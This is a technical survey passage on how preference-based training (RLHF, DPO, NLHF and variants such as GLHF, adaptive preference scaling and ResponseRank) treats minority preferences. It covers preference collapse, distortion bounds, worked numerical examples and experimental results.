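The researchers trained both models on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each test prompt they generated two answers and measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the shares predicted by the reward model. A divergence of 0 would be a perfect match. These are the results they highlight:

| | Llama-2-7B, standard | Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | OPT-1.3B, standard | OPT-1.3B, conditional matching |
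|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 | 6.81 | 7.08 |
| Average length | 108 | 254 | 110 | 229 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.85 | 1.71 |

In the best cases, the divergence fell by 29% and 41%, which is an improvement but still leaves a large mismatch. The Llama-2-7B result is for β = 1, and at β = 0.1 the divergence fell by only 13%, from 1.53 to 1.33.

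The OPT-1.3B result is for β = 0.1 and uses a different target. Xiao and colleagues divide the reward model's scores by β and treat the result as the true reward, which at β = 0.1 would turn a 70–30 split among annotators into a target of 99.98% to 0.02%. The experiment therefore tests whether the method removes the reference model's skew, but not whether it protects a minority from a small β.

The other rows are less favorable to the method. Answers more than doubled in length, and entropy fell even though the method rewards it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy on the more likely responses. They measured agreement with the reward model rather than with the annotators, and they did not have people or another model judge the answers' quality. The experiments show that the method changes the policy roughly as intended, but they do not show that it represents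 minorities better.

### Adjusting entropy separately

Slocum and colleagues offer a more flexible version. The KL penalty does two jobs, since it rewards entropy and also penalises text that the reference model finds unlikely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy reward its own weight α and keeps β for the other job. The best policy becomes

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α ).

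With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a reference model that favours A by 90 to 10 shifts the 70/30 split only to 74/26. It still makes gibberish unlikely, but has much less influence on the choice between two sensible answers.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral-7B, another small open model. The method produced more varied answers than DPO, and it reduced quality less than the usual way of getting variety, raising the sampling temperature so that each token is chosen more randomly. Variety helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts at the hardest problems in a grade-school test, the method beat DPO by 10%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

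In practice, the best results came from values of α between β and 1 rather than from full proportionality (α = 1), and quality declined as α rose. Slocum and colleagues suggest this is partly because favouring the majority filters out some of the noise in the training data.

### How much of the loss comes from preference training?

In newer models, much of the narrowing happens earlier in training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

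The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the original model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23% in DPO. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. If the fine-tuned model is the reference, a KL penalty would keep the policy close to a model that has already lost diversity.

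Some of the lost diversity consisted of incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test. The trained model's stories were also less varied, but a judge model chose them over the original model's stories more than 97% of the time. Diversity of meaning is also only a rough measure of whether a minority's views survive.

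But supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. They measured how often two independent replies to the same question match. Before fine-tuning, replies from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. With enough survey data, all four models came close to the human rate. This measure alone doesn't show that the proportions are right, because a model that answers 30/70 where people answer 70/30 would have the same rate. Still, where a developer can collect people's own answers, ordinary fine-tuning may be a simpler way to make a model's answers proportional than a new penalty.

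### When should a model match people's proportions?

A policy shouldn't match the split in annotators' preferences on factual questions. If 70% of annotators recognise the correct answer, a policy that matches them is wrong 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, so somebody has to decide which prompts those are. But collapse also does harm on factual questions. According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), preference-trained models put nearly all their probability on one option in multiple-choice tests, whether or not it is correct, so their confidence is no longer a useful guide to their accuracy.

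On questions of taste or values, matching has a price. Suppose 70% of users always want A and 30% always want B. A policy that always gives A pleases 70% of them. A matched policy pleases

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

With matching, the minority gets its preferred response 30% of the time instead of never, while the majority drops from 100% to 70%. On matters of taste, steering the model to each user works better. The case for matching is stronger when a model's replies collectively influence the public. Slocum and colleagues worry that a model that nearly always gives the majority's view will reinforce it as more people rely on models for information.

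A model can match a population's overall preferences exactly while misrepresenting the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of two equally large groups, where one prefers A 80% of the time and the other prefers it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall 50/50 split.

With more than two answers, the right proportions become unclear. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The comparisons are identical, but B is nobody's first choice in the first population and half the people's first choice in the second. Preference matching would give each answer a third in both cases, which is wrong for both if the aim is to match first choices. Kim and colleagues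 work out which populations could have produced the comparisons and choose a policy that gives each answer at least a certain fraction of its supporters' share. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against rival policies, cannot guarantee an exact match in general either, even with a modified payoff.

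Preference matching is also sensitive to wording, because it assigns probability to strings of text rather than to opinions. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicate answers can change the total probability of the view they express. If 70% of people prefer A, but A has one wording and B has ten, all accurately scored, then B gets ten times the weight it would have with one wording, and the policy expresses A only 19% of the time. To avoid this, a developer would need to group answers by meaning before matching preferences.

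When a user wants to know what people think, a model may not need to match the distribution of opinions by random sampling. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that a model may be able to state how opinion divides even when its repeated answers don't follow that division. If a model reports a 70–30 split, every user learns about the minority view, whereas sampling answers in those proportions would show it to about three users in ten.

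## What does a choice between two answers leave out, and what does that cost?

Preference collapse can happen even with an accurate reward model, but some of what people want never reaches the reward model. When annotators pick answer A over answer B, their choice doesn't record how much better they think A is, or why. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, add that annotators can't separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public, and can't ask for something that neither answer contains.

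Whether people judge for themselves or for everyone can change the result. In the college-aid example, the Pell Grant information wins only 20% of its comparisons if everyone judges for themselves. If two in five of the high-income customers instead picked the answer they thought best for students in general, it would win 52%, and the resulting chatbot would be different even though the customers and their preferences were the same.

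### What people ask for in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied 1,500 open-ended answers from PRISM, a dataset of surveys and chatbot conversations with English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries. Each participant wrote two to five sentences telling an AI model how it should always behave. The researchers sorted these answers by the values they mentioned.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, while others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds. A few wanted the model to state unpopular views. Two annotators with different ideas of truth might pick the same answer to one prompt and disagree on the next.

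People openly disagreed about other values. Of the about 15% of participants who mentioned how human-like a model should be, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails on what a model may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected.

The researchers also checked a sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. Those participants may have liked the tone and missed the errors, but a reward model would learn only that they chose those answers.

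Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale didn't train a reward model, so their study can't show how much of this information such a model would miss. A reward model could probably recover some of it. Because it takes the prompt as an input, it could learn to score human-sounding answers highly only when the user has asked for them. Its scores would then reflect the request that a model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give as an example of a conditional request that binary comparisons can't capture. The participants' answers were also short, about 40 words on average, so participants may hold values they didn't mention. Two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ = 0.49).

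### Why more comparisons don't reveal average utility

The harm from leaving out people's reasons for a choice is hard to quantify, but it is easier to analyse what happens when we don't know how strongly they prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that when choices depend on hidden context, no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank answers by average utility, however many comparisons it has. The proof needs just two answers and two possible populations. Answer A is worth 0 to everyone in both populations.

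| | Utility of B to half the people | Utility of B to the other half | Average utility of B | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Population 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

B is the better answer for population 1 and A for population 2, but both populations produce identical comparisons. Any method must rank the answers the same way for both, so it will be wrong for at least one. Recording who made each choice wouldn't help here, because in both populations half the people always choose B and half always choose A.

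If people could report their utilities as numbers, the problem would disappear. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to such reports by least squares recovers the average utility. In practice, people use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 1. Adaptive preference scaling is designed to infer how strongly people prefer an answer from ordinary comparisons instead.

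### Distortion

Theorem 3.4 assumes that people choose without error, so someone who barely prefers A picks it as reliably as someone who badly needs it. In practice, people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, so their choices give a developer some information about preference strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this information helps.

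They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that a person chooses A over B with probability

σ( b · (u(A) − u(B)) ),

where the steepness b is the same for everyone. When b is 5, people pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Gölz and colleagues then define a method's distortion as the largest value, over all possible populations, of

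best achievable average utility ÷ average utility that the method delivers.

The best achievable figure is what a developer could reach if they knew everyone's utilities and the policy had the same limit on how far it could move from the reference model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half of what it could have had. The definition allows unlimited comparisons, so distortion measures the loss from what comparisons leave out, not from a shortage of data.

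Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)).

At b = 5 this is 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933, or about 2.53.

This guarantee is much better than the one voting theorists get when they assume error-free choices. Their worst case keeps getting worse as the number of options grows, and a language model can write an almost endless number of answers.

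### Why the curve of the logistic function causes the loss

The logistic function is steepest at zero and flattens as the utility difference grows. With b = 5, someone who values A 0.1 more than B picks A 62.2% of the time, 12.2 points above an even chance. Someone who values A 1 more than B picks it 99.3% of the time, 49.3 points above. The second person has ten times as much at stake but only about four times as much influence on the recorded choices.

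Suppose four people each lose 0.1 from answer A and one person gains 1. A does more good than harm, since the losses total only 0.4, but the comparisons show a tie.

Gölz and colleagues build their worst case from such ties. Suppose about 20% of people value A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A then wins half its comparisons with each of the others, and the others tie among themselves. A's average utility is about 0.20 and each other answer's is about 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5. But because every comparison splits evenly, the data would look the same if a different answer had A's utilities. With 100 answers, a method can do no better than pick A one time in a hundred.

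Making the majority's stake smaller, and shrinking the minority to keep the ties, pushes the ratio up to the bound. The bound is the logistic curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope over the whole range:

(b/4) / (σ(b) − 1/2) = 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53.

If b is close to 0, the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range and the bound is close to 1. A developer can therefore learn more about average utility from noisier choices, but needs more of them.

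When each person supplies several comparisons, a method could in principle spot A, because the people who pick it over one answer also tend to pick it over others. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that never gives more than an even share of probability to an answer that loses head to head against every other answer. Most sensible methods, including RLHF, satisfy this condition.

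If we assume that everyone has the same b, the preferences of people who choose more carefully will look stronger than they are.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible distortion. It estimates how often each answer beats each other answer, rather than giving each answer a score, and treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and its payoff is its chance of winning the comparison minus its chance of losing. Both policies must stay close to the reference model. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither can gain by changing alone. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy that stays close enough to the reference model.

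Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A policy that always gave the same answer would lose to a policy that gave the answer most people prefer to it, so the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

The proof that NLHF meets the bound is short. Let U be the average utility of the NLHF policy and U* that of the best allowed policy. NLHF wins at least half the time against this rival. The shape of the logistic curve means that NLHF's own utility can raise its win rate by at most (b/4)U above one half, while the rival's utility lowers it by at least (σ(b) − 1/2)U*. So

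(b/4) U ≥ (σ(b) − 1/2) U*,

and rearranging gives the bound on U*/U. The guarantee holds whichever answers the reference model favours and however the developer chooses pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

NLHF doesn't prevent preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a policy that always gives A wins the game. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, point out that letting the user choose among several answers then adds little, because the answers may all be the same. They propose a game with more players that keeps the policy varied. If the user can choose from k answers sampled from its equilibrium policy, at least one beats another policy's single answer with probability k/(k + 1) or more. That is at least two thirds for two answers and 90% for nine.

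### How much worse RLHF can do

Without a KL penalty, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda count. The following ranges for its distortion come from Gölz and colleagues' formulas and assume that the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently.

| Steepness b | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of RLHF without a KL penalty |
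|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Keeping the policy close to a reference model can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially in b. The example behind this result has three answers. With b = 10, the utilities are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
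| Average | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |

Answer A is about 220 times better than B on average, and would win 73% of direct comparisons with it. But suppose almost all the answers annotators see are C, so they nearly always compare A and B with C. A beats C in 0.035% of comparisons and B beats C in 0.050%, because B's few supporters almost always pick it over C. The reward model therefore scores B above A.

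This does no harm if the policy can give C, which has the highest score and is the best answer. But if the reference model almost never writes C, the limit on how far the policy can move from that model leaves only A and B to choose from. RLHF then gives B nearly every time, and people get about 1/220 of the utility they could have had.

In this example the loss is e^b/(10b), which is only about 3 at b = 5, so the exponential growth matters mainly if people choose with almost no errors. The example also depends on annotators comparing answers that are very different from those the reference model writes. In standard RLHF, both sets of answers come from the same fine-tuned model, so they should be similar. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets match exactly.

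RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, at any value of b, if the developer doesn't draw the answers in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of answers and three equal groups of people. Everyone values the first answer at 1/3. Each new answer is worth 0 to the group that liked the previous one most, and each of the other two groups gains a little less than half of what that group lost. At b = 5, the second answer is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to each of the others. It beats the first 50.9% of the time, although average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.325.

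As the chain gets longer, the last answer's average utility falls towards zero. If annotators almost always compare neighbouring answers, each answer gets a higher reward than the one before it, and RLHF picks the last and worst. The researchers worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' pairwise votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Negatively correlated sampling also violates the independence assumption, but it doesn't necessarily produce such a chain.

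### When a good average fails a group

All these figures are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. But even with the best possible distortion, some people can lose a lot. If 70% of people value only A and 30% value only B, NLHF always gives A. No single policy has a higher average utility, so the distortion for this population is 1, but the minority gets nothing.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure distortion separately for each group, comparing what its members get from a policy with what they would get from the best single mix of answers for that group. If groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) on each. But one person may belong to several groups, defined by age, gender and expertise, and can receive answers from only one policy. Training a policy for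 every combination of K groups could require 2^K policies, with little data for each.

The Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) algorithm keeps one mix of answers per group. A user receives a weighted blend of the mixes for all the groups they belong to. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the mix and weight of every group containing that user, giving more weight to mixes that would have done better than the current blend. The final policy averages the blends from all rounds of training.

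Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, GLHF achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but small groups require more comparisons overall because fewer of the sampled people belong to them. If members of a group share a favourite answer and the policy is allowed to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

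They also measured distortion in two experiments. One used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities, generated one comparison per respondent, and tested the policies on ratings they had held back. These are the average distortions for whichever group did worst:

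| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The simulated choices in these results always followed the ratings, which corresponds to an infinite b and an infinite worst-case bound, but the actual losses were far smaller. With b = 4, the bound is 2.07, and GLHF's worst-group figures were 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers.

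In the coffee experiment, NLHF gave its worst-off group lower utility than no training did. It raised the population's average utility but lowered the average for several groups. The researchers had picked some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, so randomly chosen groups might show a smaller effect. Neither experiment tested RLHF or trained a language model.

GLHF also requires data on which groups each user belongs to, both during training and afterwards. Its guarantee covers only the groups that the developer names in advance, so a minority the developer overlooked could still lose out.

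## Does scaling the reward by strength of preference help minorities?

GLHF requires data on each user's groups. Several other methods use one reward for everyone and scale the gap between two answers' rewards by how strong the preference between them seems to be. Binary choices don't record strength, so these methods must infer it. A minority would benefit if the methods could detect when a few people care a lot about something most people barely mind. But most of the methods infer strength from how widely people agree, which tends to favour large majorities.

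### How adaptive preference scaling works

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% chance of picking one answer over another always corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. In *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this fixed link makes the reward too inflexible. They give each comparison its own scaling factor τ and predict the choice from g/τ, where g is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. A 90% chance then corresponds to a gap of 11.0 if τ is 5 and 0.22 if τ is 0.1.

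The loss comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case within a range of possible data distributions. Usually the distribution covers a whole dataset, but here it covers a single comparison. The loss for one pair is

the maximum over p of −p·g − τ₀ · KL( (p, 1 − p) ‖ (½, ½) ), with the KL term at most ρ₀.

The worst case puts weight p on −g and the rest on 0. If the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, −g is positive and gets more than half the weight. If the order is right, −g gets less than half, so a correct ranking counts for less. The parameter ρ₀ limits how far the weights can move from an even split.

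To handle the limit, Hong and colleagues introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on divergence, and add it to the price τ₀ that the loss already charges. The total, τ₀ + λ, is τ. For a given τ the worst-case weight is p = σ(−g/τ), and substituting this leaves, apart from a constant,

loss = the minimum over τ ≥ τ₀ of −τ log σ(g/τ) + ρτ, where ρ = ρ₀ − log 2.

With τ fixed at 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus a constant. Hong and colleagues also cap τ at τ_max because it could otherwise grow without bound.

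Training alternates between τ and the reward model. For each pair, the algorithm starts at τ = 1 and improves it by Newton's method, which moves τ by minus the slope of the loss divided by its curvature:

slope = H(σ(g/τ)) + ρ

curvature = (g/τ)² · σ(g/τ) · σ(−g/τ) / τ.

H is the entropy of the predicted choice, which is 0.69 when the two options are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The curvature is positive whenever the gap isn't zero, so there is only one minimum. With ρ = −0.4 and a gap of 2, the first step takes τ from 1 to 1.083 and the second to 1.088, which is the minimum to three decimal places. Hong and colleagues used three steps for robots and five for text, then updated the reward model in the usual way. Policy training uses the finished reward and doesn't use τ.

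The slope is zero when the entropy is 0.4, which happens when the scaled prediction is 86.3%. So the best τ is |g|/1.84, unless that falls outside the limits. This means τ depends only on the size of the gap that the reward model has already learned, and adds no separate information about how strongly the annotator felt. The adaptive loss does change how strongly training keeps widening the gap. At a gap of 5, the ordinary loss has almost stopped widening it, whereas the adaptive loss has a gradient with respect to the gap about 20 times as large.

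### An 80–20 split and a 90–10 split

Hong and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 covers the case where a share p of choices favour answer A. If H(p) + ρ is positive, τ ends at its lower limit, τ₀; if it is negative, τ ends at its upper limit, τ_max. In both cases, the fitted reward gap is τ · ln(p/(1 − p)).

The paper also proposes a quadratic variant, which replaces the term ρτ with ρ₀τ² − τ log 2. This variant needs no upper limit on τ, because the best τ is the larger of τ₀ and (log 2 − H(p))/(2ρ₀). The table compares the fitted gaps. The original version uses τ between 0.1 and 5 and ρ = −0.4, and the quadratic one uses τ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₀ = 0.1.

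| Share choosing A | Ordinary reward gap | Adaptive scaling | Quadratic variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.14 | 1.34 |
| 86% | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2.62 |
| 87% | 1.90 | 9.5 | 2.92 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 11.0 | 4.04 |

In the original version, the gap jumps from 0.18 to 9.5 when one more person in a hundred chooses A. The quadratic variant avoids this jump but still widens the gap for large majorities.

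Scaling the reward can help a 20% minority a lot. With an ordinary reward and β = 0.1, policy training almost eliminates the minority's answer. With the scaled gap of 0.14 and a reference model that favors neither answer, the policy gives the minority's answer 20% of the time. This matches the minority's share exactly only because τ₀ and β are both 0.1 here, but any small gap helps preserve the losing answer to some extent.

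A minority of 10% does worse under the scaled reward. With β = 1, its answer would get 10% of the policy's probability under an ordinary reward but about 0.002% under the scaled one. At β = 0.1, the ordinary reward already drives that probability close to zero, so scaling makes little practical difference. In the college-aid example, scaling would shrink the gap for the Pell Grant information from −1.39 to −0.14 if low-income students made up 20% of users, but the scaled gap would be −11.0 if they made up 10%. How much the students need the money doesn't affect either scaled gap.

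Scaling doesn't change the order of the answers either, provided that comparisons are unlimited and each answer's score can be set independently. The proof that an ordinary reward ranks answers by Borda count still works with σ(g/τ) in place of σ(g), because the scaled prediction never falls as the gap g grows. Only the distances between scores change.

Hong and colleagues also built a DPO version, Ada-DPO. It replaces the reward gap with the difference between the two answers' log-ratios and absorbs β into τ, so 1/τ acts as a separate β for each pair. On contested pairs, the policy therefore stays close to the reference model and preserves whatever that model already favours, whether or not that is the minority's answer.

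In practice the cut-off, which depends only on ρ₀, can be much lower than 86%. The best Ada-DPO settings for ρ₀ were 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for dialogue, which put the cut-off at about 72% and 66%. Smaller values of ρ₀ often performed better, but they also make the method treat more minorities as negligible.

### What the experiments tested

On three simulated robots, adaptive scaling raised the average return over ten runs:

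| Task | Ordinary loss | Adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 |

On Hopper, the reward model's accuracy at predicting choices fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.4%, so the improvement probably came from the sizes of the gaps. The best Ant and Hopper runs used τ_max = 1, so they only shrank gaps relative to the ordinary loss. The method may therefore work without the stretching that hurts small minorities.

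The robot experiments involved no disagreement between people, because Hong and colleagues calculated every label from the simulator's one true reward. A policy that follows that reward more closely is therefore simply better. The results are evidence that the method helps a reward model learn strength of preference, but not evidence of how it affects minorities.

The text experiments did use human choices. Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's early comparisons, then had Claude 2 judge its answers to 800 prompts against those of the fine-tuned starting model. Ordinary DPO won 53.4% of the time and the quadratic Ada-DPO won 56.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 800 prompts. The judge also applied a single standard of helpfulness and harmlessness, so the win rate doesn't measure whose preferences the model satisfied.

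In the summarisation data, pairs that annotators judged with higher confidence had a higher τ on average, which is the best sign that τ follows human strength of preference. *MixDPO* (2026) objects that adaptive scaling still treats strength as fixed, and instead models it as varying across a population. Another variant in the same family, γ-PO, adjusts a target margin for each comparison during training, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

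### Margins for subjective prompts

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, start from disagreement itself. They want a reward model to predict what fraction of users would prefer an answer, and most training pairs have only one annotator. So they had Llama-3 70B vote ten times on each pair and turned the votes into a margin:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5.

A 5–5 vote gives a margin m of 0, and a unanimous vote gives a margin of 1. The loss becomes −log σ(g − m), where g is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, so the gap between the two rewards has to be larger when the simulated voters agree. The researchers call this reward regularisation.

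The margin has a milder effect than adaptive scaling. If the synthetic votes match the human split, the reward gap rises from 1.39 to 1.81 for an 80–20 pair and from 2.20 to 2.91 for a 90–10 pair. Evenly split pairs stay at zero. Because the margin never shrinks a gap, it slightly increases every majority's advantage and gives minorities on contested pairs no protection in absolute terms.

The test compared the reward model's predictions with three annotators' estimates of how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. For the 106 subjective pairs, whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the method raised the correlation between predictions and estimates from 0.572 to 0.626. For prompts with one correct answer, the correlation stayed at about 0.80. The improvement is small for a sample of 106 pairs, and the estimates were three people's guesses about the public.

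Padmakumar and colleagues treat a dissenter as a person with a legitimate different view, which most reward models don't do. But that view only reduces the majority's margin. They acknowledge that their version takes a majority vote and doesn't solve the problem of "the tyranny of the majority". The simulated voters are another weakness, because preference-trained models tend to be overconfident, so ten votes from Llama probably agree more than ten people's would.

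### Ranking one annotator's choices by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses evidence of preference strength beyond the choice itself, such as how strong the annotator said the preference was, how quickly they chose, or how many other annotators agreed. Some people read faster or give more extreme ratings, so one person's signal may not be comparable with another's. ResponseRank therefore sorts comparisons by strength only within groups where the signal means roughly the same thing, usually one annotator's comparisons. *PEBS* (2026) addresses a similar problem in 0–100 scores by estimating a correction for each rater.

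Training makes the reward gaps follow the sorted order. The method adds an anchor with a gap of 0 at the bottom of each list, then uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which comparisons take their places one at a time with probability proportional to e^gap. If the stronger preference has a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the correct order has probability

e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

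If the gaps were swapped, the probability would be only 0.22, so minimizing the loss increases the gap for the stronger preference. A list with one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Unlike τ, a ranking of each annotator's own preferences by strength can show that a minority cares more. Suppose each user in the college-aid example makes four comparisons, one about the grant and three others that each have a gap of 1. Low-income students rank the grant comparison as their strongest preference, and high-income users rank it as their weakest. The best gap for the grant information is then about +0.28 instead of −1.39, so the chatbot would learn to mention it. With only two comparisons per user, the gap is still negative, at −0.20. Exaggerating a preference also has a downside, because moving it up the list moves another down. However, the same calculation would also help a fifth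 of users who love a conspiracy theory.

The evidence so far favours a different signal. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, which has four annotations per comparison, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models.

| Strength signal | Compared within one annotator's data? | Result against the ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | No | 3.0 points higher |
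| Stated strength, slight or clear | Yes | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Response time | Yes | Poor |

MultiPref's annotators also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which may have obscured the link between the time they took and the strength of their preferences. They could state only two levels of strength, so each list could hold at most two comparisons.

How ResponseRank treats a dissenter depends on how it measures preference strength. Stated strength records which of the dissenter's preferences matter more to them, although everyone still shares one reward. Under agreement, the signal that worked, a 4–0 pair ranks above a 3–1 pair, so the lone dissenter's choice counts as evidence that the majority's preference is weak. This is useful if the dissenter made a mistake or found the answers hard to tell apart. But if the dissenter belongs to a minority with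 strong views, the method wrongly treats the size of the majority as the strength of its preference.

### Treating dissenters as unreliable judges

A further set of models scales the reward gap by annotator. They assume that everyone shares one reward but that some people follow it more reliably:

P(annotator i prefers A to B) = σ( bᵢ · (r(A) − r(B)) ).

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets the steepness bᵢ range from −1 to 1. An ideal annotator has a steepness of 1, a spammer who clicks at random has 0, and an adversary who reliably picks the worse answer has −1. The paper's algorithm estimates the rewards and each annotator's steepness together, without needing questions with known answers. A 2013 model called Crowd-BT had already estimated how often each worker reported the true order.

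These models suit tasks with a right answer, but on matters of taste or values they can be worse for a minority than ordinary averaging. Suppose 70 annotators always prefer short answers and 30 always prefer long ones. The model fits best if the 70 have positive steepness and the 30 have negative steepness. It then counts every vote for a long answer as evidence for short ones, and so treats a 70–30 split as unanimous support for short answers.

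*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) shows that the majority decides who counts as the adversary. Reversing the sign of the reward and of everyone's steepness leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data can't show which side is right. The method starts by trusting everyone equally, so the larger side determines the sign of the reward, which the paper calls "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". In 200 runs with simulated annotators, the method always recovered the true reward with three reliable annotators and one adversary, and never with one reliable annotator and three adversaries.

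Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the same idea to language models. RE-PO assumes that each pair has one noise-free preference, and it estimates the probability that each recorded choice matches it. If the current model gives A a 90% chance of being better, and an annotator who is right 70% of the time picks B, the probability that this choice is correct is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 21%.

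Training then counts the vote for B as 21% of a vote for B and 79% of a vote for A. On MultiPref, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, from 36.7% to 41.1%. It rated most of the 227 annotators as reliable and gave the rest less weight. The annotators given less weight may have been careless, or they may have had different tastes, since Zhang and colleagues traced many of the disagreements in this dataset to taste. The win rate can't show which explanation is right because the AI judge applies a single standard.

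Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, go further and predict steepness, which they call rationality, from personal characteristics. Using 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, they estimate that, compared with baseline groups, living in the United States raises it by 0.158, being aged 55 to 64 raises it by 0.283, and having a religion in the "other" category lowers it by 0.035. They interpret these differences as varying reliability, but the model has only one reward, so people whose preferences differ from it also look less rational. The model can't distinguish whether a religious minority scores lower because its members chose carelessly or because they wanted something else.

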